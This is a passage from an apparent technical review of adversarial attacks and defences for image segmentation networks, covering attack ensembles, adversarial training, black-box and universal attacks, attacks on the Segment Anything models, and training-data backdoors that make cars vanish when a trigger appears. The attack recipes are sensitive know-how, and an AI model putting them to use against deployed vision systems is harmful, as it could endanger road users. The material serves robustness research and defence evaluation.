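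Halmosi and Jelasity suspect gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients misleading without removing the damaging perturbations. PGD would then follow the gradients in unhelpful directions and stall. A second result is consistent with this explanation. On the two networks trained with batches in which half the images were attacked, ALMA prox often failed to make the network misclassify 99% of pixels, while the cruder DAG attack did better.

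Another warning sign is a score that hardly changes as the budget grows. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker could turn any photograph into uniform grey, so a working attack must eventually destroy the segmentation. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that SegFormer networks trained on restyled images fell to about 80% of their clean accuracy and then hardly changed as the attack grew stronger. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. A flat curve under FGSM more likely means that one large step is a poor attack than that the network can withstand any budget.

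### The SEA ensemble

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) built a standard test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. SEA runs three white-box attacks under an l-infinity budget, each with its own loss, and keeps the worst outcome.

Two of the losses are the Jensen–Shannon loss and masked cross-entropy, which both stop misclassified pixels from dominating the gradient. The third is a balanced version of masked cross-entropy, and it targets mIoU. An attacker can't optimise pooled mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on the pixel counts of the whole test set. Dropping the false positives from the denominator gives an upper bound that does split into images:

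$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

K is the number of classes, and N_s is the number of pixels whose true class is s. In the bound, each correctly classified pixel of class s is weighted by 1/N_s, whichever image it is in. The balanced loss therefore divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, which Croce and colleagues count on the training set. If road has 100 times as many pixels as bicycle, a bicycle pixel gets 100 times the weight of a road pixel.

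AutoPGD runs for 300 steps on each loss, starting with a budget larger than the final one and then shrinking it. For a final budget of 8/255, it runs 90 steps at 16/255, clips the perturbation to 12/255, runs another 90 steps, clips to 8/255 and runs the last 120. Croce and colleagues adopted this schedule because attacks at the final budget sometimes got stuck whatever the loss. Larger budgets eventually brought accuracy to zero, which also showed that the networks' gradients were still informative. With the same total number of steps, the shrinking budget beat both a constant budget and three shorter runs from random starting points in almost every case.

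The last stage of SEA picks one of the three attacked versions of each image. For pixel accuracy, it takes the version with the lowest accuracy. For pooled mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others, and there are too many combinations to try them all. SEA therefore starts with the single attack that gives the lowest pooled mIoU. It then goes through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever that lowers the pooled mIoU, and repeats until no switch lowers it further. Five to ten rounds are usually enough.

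The next table compares SEA with the older attacks run for 300 steps, again as pooled mIoU in per cent. Croce and colleagues trained the last two networks themselves, using a method described below for the PASCAL VOC network.

| Defended network | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet with DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 2/255 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| UPerNet, two-step adversarial training, ADE20K | 1/255 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
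| UPerNet, five-step adversarial training, PASCAL VOC | 4/255 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| same network | 8/255 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| same network | 12/255 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

SEA reduced the DDC-AT network's mIoU from 76% on clean images to zero at 4/255. On the five-step network, SEA made little difference at 4/255, but at 12/255 it cut pixel accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 45.3% for SegPGD and 56.6% for CosPGD.

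Those gaps overstate how bad the older losses are. SEA uses 900 steps in total, while Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD and SegPGD with fixed step sizes and a constant budget. When Matyasko and colleagues later ran every loss with AutoPGD and the shrinking budget, CosPGD reduced the same network's score at 12/255 to 12.6%, compared with 26.4% in the earlier setup. More than half of CosPGD's deficit against SEA therefore came from how the attack set its step size and budget, not from its loss.

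SEA gives stable results. Going from 300 to 500 steps per loss lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points, and scores on the five-step network varied by a few tenths of a point between random seeds. On 160 PASCAL VOC images, masked cross-entropy with the SEA schedule made 99% of pixels wrong in every image at 32/255, while ALMA prox, which searches for the smallest change, failed on 77% of the images.

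However, all three attacks need useful gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that, because SEA contains no black-box attack, it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that relies on gradient masking.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

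At each training update, the developer attacks the current network with a few steps of PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With k attack steps, training takes about k + 1 times as much computation as usual.

The number of attack steps used in training matters more for segmentation networks than for classifiers. On ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with a two-step attack are enough to produce a robust classifier. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet on PASCAL VOC in the same way, starting from an ordinary ImageNet backbone, and got an mIoU of 0.1% at 4/255. They attribute this to segmentation being harder to attack. Two steps can't change the predicted class of most pixels in an image, so the network never trains on anything close to its worst case.

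The proposed remedy, PIR-AT, changes only the starting point of training. The backbone comes from a classifier already adversarially trained on ImageNet, and the rest of the network is initialised at random. The robust ConvNeXt-T backbone classifies 49.5% of ImageNet images correctly at 4/255, compared with 0% for the ordinary one. Segmentation training then adapts features that already resist small changes, which probably explains why it succeeds with a weaker attack and in less time.

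The table gives pooled mIoU for UPerNet with this backbone, clean and under SEA. All the adversarial training used a budget of 4/255.

| Dataset and training | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary backbone | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VOC, ordinary backbone | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| VOC, PIR-AT | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
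| VOC, ordinary backbone | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| VOC, ordinary backbone | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 5.1 |
| VOC, PIR-AT | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| ADE20K, ordinary backbone | 5 | 128 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| ADE20K, PIR-AT | 2 | 128 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| ADE20K, PIR-AT | 5 | 32 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| ADE20K, PIR-AT | 5 | 128 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

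On PASCAL VOC, 50 epochs of PIR-AT match or beat 300 epochs from an ordinary backbone, a sixfold reduction. On ADE20K the reduction is fourfold. Neither figure includes the adversarial training of the classifier, which users can skip only because other researchers have published the weights.

Croce and colleagues tried training with the losses that make SEA strong and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this, because the Jensen–Shannon loss gives almost no gradient on confidently wrong pixels, which a network in training has to correct.

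### Ten attacks on 22 defended networks

Halmosi and colleagues ran the broadest retest of these defences. They doubted the published results because the defended networks kept nearly all their accuracy on unperturbed images, whereas robust image classifiers normally lose some.

Their attack set has ten members, all limited to 8/255:

- four attacks from an earlier version of SEA, which had four losses instead of three
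- two new attacks, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, which replace PGD's fixed steps with the Adam optimiser and run for 200 steps. The first maximises cross-entropy, and the second minimises the cosine similarity between the network's raw scores and the true label
- ALMA prox, a related attack called PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes. These have no fixed budget, so Halmosi and colleagues scaled their results back to 8/255.

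For every image, they kept the attack that did the most damage on the measure in question.

Of the 22 networks, four were trained with DDC-AT, eight with PGD, eight with SegPGD and two with PIR-AT. The first three groups cover PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on both Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. DDC-AT and the published versions of PGD and SegPGD training fill half of each batch with clean images, so Halmosi and colleagues also trained PGD and SegPGD networks on attacked images only. They had to train all the SegPGD networks themselves because the original weights were not public.

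The table shows some of the results, with the clean score before the arrow and the attacked score after it, in per cent.

| Network and training | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, standard | 93.1 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 | 52.6 → 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 92.8 → 0.0 | 63.9 → 0.0 | 51.0 → 0.0 |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 91.8 → 0.0 | 59.7 → 0.0 | 47.3 → 0.0 |
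| PGD, all attacked | 83.8 → 51.5 | 32.7 → 16.4 | 33.1 → 17.6 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 83.3 → 69.8 | 31.2 → 20.3 | 32.4 → 22.7 |
| PSPNet, VOC, SegPGD, half attacked | 88.2 → 0.2 | 51.6 → 0.0 | 55.8 → 0.1 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 36.1 → 13.3 |
| UPerNet, VOC, PIR-AT | 92.8 → 71.8 | 72.1 → 32.8 | 74.1 → 13.2 |

No network trained on half-clean batches kept more than 0.5% pixel accuracy under attack. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 17.0% after 100 attack steps for their own PSPNet, trained on PASCAL VOC with a seven-step attack. Different image preparation doesn't explain the gap, since Halmosi and colleagues could reproduce the published values when they copied the original procedures. They also searched for the smallest damaging change and again found little robustness. The half-clean networks withstood changes of up to about 0.5/255 and the standard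 ones up to 0.25/255, both below one step of the colour scale.

Training on attacked images gave only partial protection, and it helped more on Cityscapes than on PASCAL VOC. The PASCAL VOC figures are inflated because most pixels there are background. The PSPNet trained with SegPGD had mostly learned to recognise and protect that background. On object pixels alone, its accuracy was 38.5% on clean images and 9.1% under attack.

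No single attack was enough to check a robustness score. A DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT for Cityscapes had a clean image-wise mIoU of 49.6%, which fell to 45.3% under DAG with the smaller step and to 0.6% under PAdam-Cos. The attacks from SEA were usually the most damaging against the PIR-AT networks.

### Do the best networks give up small objects?

The PIR-AT result needs a closer look because its pooled and image-wise scores differ so widely. Halmosi and colleagues confirmed the pooled scores of Croce and colleagues to within two points, but image-wise mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. That is no better than the image-wise score of the PSPNet trained with SegPGD on attacked images only, even though PIR-AT's pooled score is more than five times as high. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that PIR-AT networks learn to resist attacks on large objects at the expense of small ones, which barely affect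 a pooled score. In their example images, the attack deletes several small birds entirely but leaves much of a large bird.

Their supplementary results suggest that object size is not the whole explanation. Under the weakest attacks in the set, the smaller PIR-AT network had a pixel accuracy of 92.4% and a pooled mIoU of 69.1%, both close to the clean scores, but its image-wise mIoU fell 54 points to 20.0%. Far too few pixels had changed for vanished objects to account for that drop.

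Stray pixels are one possible cause. If an attack creates a speck of a class that the image doesn't contain, and the score counts that class as an IoU of 0, the image's average falls sharply. An image with two perfectly segmented classes and eight such specks would score about 20%. Halmosi and colleagues' published formula averages over all classes and has no rule for absent ones. The bird images are evidence of a bias towards large objects, but measuring that bias would require scores broken down by object size.

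### What robustness costs on clean images

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that segmentation networks face the same trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as classifiers, and that weak tests had hidden it. Their own results strongly support this. Training PSPNet only on attacked images roughly halved its clean mIoU on Cityscapes and cut it from 68.9% to about 24% on PASCAL VOC.

Much of that loss seems to come from the training recipe. Croce and colleagues also trained a PSPNet for PASCAL VOC on attacked images only, and it kept an mIoU of 68.9% on clean images and 11.2% under SEA at 8/255. They used a robust backbone, five attack steps instead of three, and a perturbation budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255 during training. No experiment tests these three changes separately.

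Even the better recipe, PIR-AT, reduces clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on the dataset. For UPerNet on PASCAL VOC, it lowered clean mIoU by two points, from 77.2% to 75.2%. On ADE20K, clean mIoU fell from 41.1% to 31.7%, and an attack at 4/255 reduced the remaining mIoU by almost half. Increasing the training attack from two steps to five on ADE20K lowered clean mIoU by three points and raised mIoU at 4/255 by two points.

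### Newer defences and newer tests

Recent work has refined both attacks and defenses but settled little. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* uses its EroSeg attack to generate training images. The table shows its mIoU results for DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with seven attack steps in training. RP-PGD, a 2025 attack, concentrates on object regions and boundaries.

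| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| PGD | 65.8 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| RP-PGD | 69.3 | 39.1 | 26.0 |
| EroSeg | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

EroSeg substantially improves clean mIoU, but its gain in robustness is doubtful. Its lead over RP-PGD is 0.6 points, while doubling the number of attack steps in the test lowers every defended network's score by about 13 points. The only other test was a Carlini–Wagner attack, which did less damage than either version of PGD. The training objective also adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, as the failed defences all did. Until someone tests these networks with SEA or a similar ensemble of attacks, their robustness remains unproven.

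Tests by Matyasko and colleagues in 2026 found that DDC-AT, one of the older defences, gives some protection against very small perturbations. At 0.25/255, the TsallisPGD attack left a Cityscapes PSPNet with an mIoU of 32.8% with DDC-AT and 5.6% without it. At 1/255, the mIoU with DDC-AT fell to 2.1%.

PIR-AT has held up much better. On the PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 8/255, pixel accuracy was 71.7% under SEA, 71.8% under the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues, and 71.2% when Matyasko and colleagues combined several settings of their loss. These results from three different ensembles differ by less than a point, which is good evidence that a better gradient attack would not lower pixel accuracy much further. Pooled mIoU varied more, from 32.8% to 36.3%.

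### A checklist for a claimed defence

1. **Steps.** Look for a curve of the score against the number of attack steps, up to several hundred. If the score is still falling at the last point, the true value is lower.
2. **Losses.** Expect at least three, with the worst result kept for each image. SEA is a reasonable minimum for l-infinity budgets.
3. **Large budgets.** The score should approach zero as the budget grows. If it levels off, suspect the attack.
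4. **Attacks without gradients.** Perturbations made on another network should do less damage than a white-box attack. If they do more, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
5. **Training data.** Check what share of each batch was attacked. Treat any clean share as a reason for harder tests.
6. **Clean score.** Compare it with a standard network of the same design, prepared and scored in the same way. Some papers average predictions over mirrored copies of clean images only, which flatters the clean score.
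7. **Small objects and background.** Ask for scores per class, per image and without the background, along with the rule for classes that an image doesn't contain.
8. **Weights.** Prefer defences whose trained networks are public. Outsiders could overturn the DDC-AT results directly because Xu, Zhao and Jia had released theirs.

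## Transferred, universal and query-based attacks

An attacker who cannot read a network's weights cannot compute its gradients, which PGD and its successors need. One way around this is to attack a substitute network, or surrogate, and hope that the perturbation also fools the target. Another is to query the target with altered images and keep the alterations that damage its output. An attacker who has no time to compute during the attack can prepare a universal perturbation, a single fixed change applied to every image. These attacks usually do less damage than a white-box attack with the same perturbation budget, so resistance to them is weak evidence of robustness. They are more useful for estimating what an outsider could achieve.

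### Why attacks carry over poorly

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, trained surrogates and targets on separate halves of the PASCAL VOC training set. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, SegPGD cut the mIoU of a PSPNet surrogate from 71.6% to 13.9%, but the same images cut the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ target only from 70.7% to 61.7%. Plain PGD reduced the target's mIoU to 61.5%, so SegPGD's better white-box loss gave no advantage in transfer.

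Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, offer two explanations for why attacks transfer poorly between segmentation networks. First, networks use context, so one that recognises a rider can still label the perturbed motorcycle correctly. In their tests, attacks succeeded more often after they blacked out the background. Second, a perturbation fits the features its surrogate relies on. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the output differed clearly between FCN, PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab.

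SegTrans therefore attacks fragments of the image. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a randomly placed square of 32 × 32 pixels in each, and blacks out the rest. Each attack step uses five such copies and raises their total loss on the surrogate f_s:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{5} L_{CE}\big(f_s((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\, y\big)$$

The mask m_j is 1 inside the kept squares and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Since the surrogate never receives the whole scene, the perturbation cannot depend on the surrogate's use of context. New masks at every step also keep the perturbation from fitting one set of features.

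Song and colleagues report an "attack success rate", which is the drop in mIoU in percentage points. The table instead shows the mIoU remaining after attacks made on an FCN. The last column gives the typical change to a pixel value, out of the 8 steps allowed, estimated from the published image-similarity scores for PASCAL VOC. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and EBAD combines several surrogates.

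| Attack | DeepLabV3+, VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 60.6 | 0 |
| PGD | 37.7 | 41.9 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 36.5 | 40.2 | 3.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.5 | 26.9 | 6.2 |
| EBAD | 25.7 | 22.3 | 3.3 |
| SegTrans | 13.0 | 11.1 | 7.5 |

Across 12 pairings of surrogate, target and dataset, SegTrans beat EBAD by an average of 8.5 points. But SegTrans used nearly the whole perturbation budget, while PGD and EBAD used less than half. Some of its lead may therefore come from larger perturbations rather than from the masks, and MI-FGSM's results support this explanation. A comparison at equal perturbation size would show whether it is right.

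Song and colleagues' results contradict their further conclusion that the choice of surrogate has little impact. The next table shows the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet101 backbone on PASCAL VOC after SegTrans attacks using each surrogate design and backbone.

| Surrogate design | MobileNet | ResNet50 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 40.6 | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| PSPNet | 41.9 | 17.5 | 16.1 |
| DeepLabV1 | 37.6 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
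| DeepLabV3+ | 50.7 | 16.8 | 5.1 (the target itself) |

The surrogate's backbone affects how well the attack transfers far more than the design built on it. Attacks built on an FCN with the target's backbone worked as well as attacks built on the target itself, while a DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNet backbone was the worst surrogate. Many segmentation networks start from one of a few public backbones, so an attacker who guesses the right one may not need the target's weights. The test covered only convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how well SegTrans transfers to transformers such as SegFormer.

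Attacks probably also transfer better when the surrogate and target share training data. With a PSPNet surrogate and a DeepLabV3+ target, plain PGD lowered the target's score by 39 points in Song and colleagues' tests, but by only 9 in those of Li and colleagues, who trained the two networks on separate images. If the SegTrans networks shared a training set, the SegTrans results overstate what an attacker with different data could do.

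### Attacking without a segmentation network

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of their paper, do without a surrogate segmentation network altogether. They train a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, on images paired with their label maps. Such a model estimates how a small change to an image x makes it more or less probable, either on its own or given a label map y. Bayes' rule combines the two estimates:

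$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The left side is the direction in which to change the image so that the label map describes it better. The attack steps in the opposite direction, using this in place of the gradient of a network's loss that PGD would use. Li and colleagues withhold the label map in a tenth of the training steps, so one diffusion model can supply both terms. The attacker still needs a labelled training set and a label map for each image they attack.

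In the 2024 preprint, the generative attack had mixed results on semantic segmentation. It did slightly better than PGD transferred from the PSPNet, leaving the DeepLabV3+ with 57.2% after 30 steps at 8/255. The strongest transfer attack, which disrupts the surrogate's most influential internal features, left 36.7%. The generative attack did better at finding camouflaged objects, a two-class task, where it beat six transfer attacks on most targets. Li and colleagues explain that their method does not follow classification errors, so with many classes it has trouble finding the easiest mistake to cause.

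### One perturbation for every image

Metzen and colleagues introduced universal perturbations for segmentation in 2017. They use the usual gradient steps but average the loss over m training images, so that a single pattern ξ has to work on all of them:

$$\min_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} L\big(\theta,\, x_k+\xi,\, y_k^{\text{target}}\big)$$

When the goal is a fixed map, y_k is the same for every image, so in a moving car the map would soon stop matching the surroundings. Removing pedestrians instead requires a separate target for each image, so the result changes with the scene and stays plausible. Although the same noise must hide people wherever they stand, it hid most pedestrian pixels on new images.

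Metzen and colleagues computed these patterns on the network they attacked. An attacker without access to that network would have to compute one on a surrogate, which brings back the transfer problem, or use a pattern that needs no network. Li and colleagues tested one such pattern, a universal checkerboard, on camouflaged objects. It raised the mean absolute error of a transformer-based network only from 0.026 to 0.029, and that of an older VGG-based network from 0.048 to 0.072. A search with 10,000 queries per image raised the errors to 0.175 and 0.435, respectively.

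### Searching with queries

In a decision-based attack, the attacker can submit images but receives only the final labels, without probabilities. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this for segmentation, in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. They found the search harder than for a classifier, even though each response labels every pixel and so carries much more information than a classifier's single label.

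- **No single boundary.** Against a classifier, the attacker can start from a heavily distorted image that gets the wrong label, then shrink the distortion while the label stays wrong. In segmentation, shrinking the distortion gradually restores correct pixels, so there is no clear point at which to stop.
- **Interference.** A change that flips some pixels often returns others, flipped earlier, to their original class.
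- **Size.** The attack has to change the labels of as many pixels as possible by choosing among a huge number of input changes. A colour image of 1024 × 512 has about 1.6 million values.

The Discrete Linear Attack (DLA) shrinks the search space by perturbing the image in stripes, changing each row or each column by either +ε or −ε. An image with 1,024 columns therefore needs only 1,024 choices for vertical stripes. The attack spends the first fifth of its queries on random horizontal and vertical stripes and keeps the pattern that gives the lowest mIoU. It then reverses the signs in the whole image, in halves, in quarters and so on, and keeps each reversal that lowers mIoU further.

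*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who may change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. It uses reinforcement learning to pick the pixels, and searches the region of each predicted class separately because a search over the whole image tends to concentrate its queries on a few easy regions. Earlier methods rewarded any label change since the last step, even when a wrong label became right again. SegPAR compares each label with the original prediction, giving +1 for a newly flipped pixel and −1 for one that reverts.

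The table shows mIoU in per cent on Cityscapes. DLA has a perturbation budget of 8/255, and SegPAR is limited to 1,000 queries. The clean scores differ because the two teams used different trained networks.

| Network | Clean | DLA, 50 queries | DLA, 200 queries | Clean | SegPAR | Pixels SegPAR changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 77.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 3.5% |
| DeepLabV3 | 77.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 79.8 | 10.1 | 3.3% |
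| SegFormer | 80.4 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 80.2 | 34.1 | 4.0% |

DLA barely improves between 50 and 200 queries. It had already lowered SegFormer's mIoU to 18.9% after 10 queries, only two of which tried new stripes. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the stripes rather than the search. If so, limiting queries would offer little protection. DLA was less effective on ADE20K, where 50 queries lowered SegFormer's mIoU from 43.7% to 28.9%.

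SegPAR's changes are less sparse than the percentages suggest, since 3.5% of a full-size Cityscapes image is about 73,000 pixels. To guide its attack, SegPAR needs only the network's prediction on the clean image, whereas DLA uses mIoU, which requires a label map.

Both studies found SegFormer more robust than the convolutional networks. That may hold only for weak attacks, because the white-box attack CosPGD reduced a small SegFormer to zero on ADE20K. Results for the defence DDC-AT show more clearly that testing only with queries can miss a defence's failure. Under SegPAR, a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT scored 40.5% on Cityscapes, compared with 5.7% for the undefended one, but white-box tests by Halmosi and colleagues reduced DDC-AT networks to zero.

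### Models that segment whatever the user names

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, segments the object that a user marks with a click or a box. SAM 2 tracks the object through a video. SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object.

Hiding an object from these models is easier than hiding it from a fixed-class segmentation network. A fixed-class network has to give every pixel one of its labels, so hiding a pedestrian means raising the score of another class, such as road. SAM only decides whether each pixel belongs to the requested object and can return an empty mask, so the attacker only has to push scores below a threshold. Testers compare SAM's mask with the requested object, so an mIoU near zero means that the object is missing from the mask, not that the model has mislabelled a whole scene.

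An attacker usually doesn't know what the user will click on. But SAM's image encoder processes the picture without using the prompt, so every click relies on the same image features. An attack that pushes these features away from their clean values can work for all prompts. The encoder is also public, and developers build specialised models on it, for example for medical images. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack such models using only SAM's encoder. For each image, they find a region of perturbations that disrupt the encoder and sample from it, because a region is more likely than a single point to overlap with the derived model's weaknesses. They report gains of up to 12.7% over earlier attacks. Like SegTrans, the attack exploits a shared backbone. Attackers can also plant backdoors in SAM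 by tampering with its training.

Attacks on SAM largely fail on SAM 2. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the universal attack DarkSAM cut SAM's performance by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. SAM 2 stores the user's first prompt and features from earlier frames, and both help it recover the object when one frame is misleading. The paper's attack, UAP-SAM2, adds the same noise to every frame. It optimises the noise for random prompts spread over 256 regions of the frame, pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values, and makes consecutive frames look unrelated. With noise limited to 10/255 and click prompts, it lowered the smallest SAM 2's average video mIoU from above 76% to 37.7%. The best of seven adapted attacks lowered it to 49.0%.

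### Attacks on SAM 3's presence decision

Before SAM 3 returns any mask for a phrase, it estimates whether the named concept is in the image at all. The final score of candidate mask i is

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

where σ turns a raw score into a probability, ℓ_i is the candidate's own score and p is the presence score, which all candidates share. With a threshold of 0.5, a mask with a probability of 0.9 disappears if the presence probability falls to 0.5, because the product is 0.45. Lowering one number can therefore remove every mask at once.

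In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a universal perturbation around this weakness, using SAM 3's public weights and only 100 training images. Their attack, UCD, lowers the final scores, shrinks and displaces the remaining masks, and disturbs the image features. At 8/255, it cut average precision, a standard score for object masks, from 59.4% to 18.7% across five datasets. The same perturbation cut SAM 3.1's average precision from 45.8% to 13.7% without access to that model. In 15-frame videos, attacking only the first frame lowered precision on the remaining clean frames by 4 points.

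The presence score controls SAM 3's output less than this design suggests. When UCD's score term targeted only the presence score, precision was still 57.3%. It fell to 37.5% when the term targeted the candidates' own scores instead, and to 18.7% when it targeted both. Removing the feature term weakened the attack more than removing any other part. An earlier attack on the SAM family, retrained for SAM 3, lowered precision to 21.8%, so targeting SAM 3's specific design reduced it by only about three more points.

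*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvPCS, an attack designed to find one perturbation that works for clicks, boxes and phrases. It trains against the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For text, a language model generates several versions of the phrase, and the attack picks the one with the highest presence score. It chooses among three click positions and several box sizes in the same way. It then pushes the presence score and the local object scores towards a probability of 1% for all three prompt types together.

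With a perturbation limit of 10/255, AdvPCS reduced SAM 3's average mIoU from 81.7% to 2.5% on single images and from 77.7% to 18.3% on video. With text prompts on SA-CO, a dataset released with SAM 3, the image score fell from 87.5% to 0.07%. The attack was least effective with box prompts. On one video dataset, SAM 3 still scored 39.6% with boxes but only 6.3% with clicks, probably because a box already shows where the object is and how large.

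The two studies report conflicting results for the older UAP-SAM2 attack. In the AdvPCS tests it reduced SAM 3's average image mIoU to 11.6%, whereas in the UCD tests it lowered average precision by less than three points. The UCD comparison used a smaller budget and trained each attack for one pass over 100 images, while the AdvPCS comparison trained on 1,500 frames for 15 rounds. The attacks compared with UCD may therefore have had too little training.

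Several simple defences failed:

- **Rephrasing the prompt.** Wang and colleagues combined SAM 3's answers to four wordings of each phrase. Precision on clean images fell to 16.6%, lower than the undefended model's score under attack.
- **Retraining the final layers.** Training on clean and attacked images preserved clean precision at 60.6%, but the original perturbation still reduced it to 20.8%. A perturbation retrained against the new layers left 32.3%. An attacker could just reuse the old one, so the higher figure is no evidence of robustness.
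- **Filtering unstable video masks.** With one attacked frame, the filter reduced the loss from 4.0 to 2.5 points, but clean precision fell from 47.5% to 31.4%.
- **Distorting the input or pruning weights.** Against AdvPCS, adding spatter or saturating the colours lowered clean mIoU from about 70% to 40%, while the attacked score stayed below 15%. Removing 60% of the weights left almost nothing even on clean images.

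None of these defences adversarially trains the image encoder, which the attacks exploit across prompts. Zhou and colleagues also caution in both papers that their attacks may not carry over to conventional semantic segmentation networks, which have no presence decision or unlabelled masks for the attacks to suppress or empty.

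## Backdoors planted during training

The attacks described so far change the image but not the trained network. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. For example, the attacker might contribute street scenes that contain a certain sticker, along with label maps that mark every car as road. A network trained on these scenes segments ordinary streets well but labels cars as road when the sticker appears. The attacker only needs a way to add images and label maps to the dataset.

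### How poisoned labels create a backdoor

For each poisoned image, the attacker adds the trigger and relabels the pixels of a victim class as a target class t. With M equal to 1 on the victim pixels and 0 elsewhere, the new label map is

$$y' = (1-M)\odot y + M\, t$$

The developer then unknowingly minimises the sum of two losses, where T(x) is the image with the trigger added:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(\theta, T(x), y')$$

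Cars are labelled as cars in the clean training images and as road in the poisoned ones, which contain the trigger. To keep the loss low on both, the network has to make the label depend on the trigger. The rest of each poisoned label map is correct, so the network also learns to label the other classes correctly when the trigger is present.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which here means the share of victim pixels that get the target label when the trigger is present. (Song and colleagues used the same name for a drop in mIoU.)

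A normal test set has no triggers, so its mIoU can't reveal the backdoor. Gradient attacks such as PGD and SEA don't reveal it either. They search for changes of up to about 8/255 per pixel value, whereas a sticker used as a trigger changes a few thousand pixels by much more. They also reduce the mIoU of undefended networks to nearly zero with or without a backdoor, so their scores can't distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones.

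### Choosing what disappears

A trigger in a classifier changes the label of the whole image, whereas in segmentation the attacker can also choose which part of the scene to change. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, relabelled one class of object and left the rest of the label map intact. In the Object-Free Backdoor Attack (Mao and colleagues, 2023), the trigger sits on the victim object. The attacker can therefore pick the victim class at the time of the attack, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

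The trigger can also be placed away from the victim object. According to *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023), Li and colleagues had already used a black line along the top of every poisoned image. Lan and colleagues instead use a small printable picture that can go anywhere outside the victim object. Because segmentation networks use context, a picture of Hello Kitty on a wall can change the label of a car elsewhere in the scene. The basic version of the attack places the trigger at random, and a second version places it as close to the victim as possible. A third keeps the random position but also gives 50,000 other pixels in each poisoned image the label of a random class from the same image. Lan and colleagues argue that the network can't predict these labels from nearby pixels and so learns to use more of the scene.

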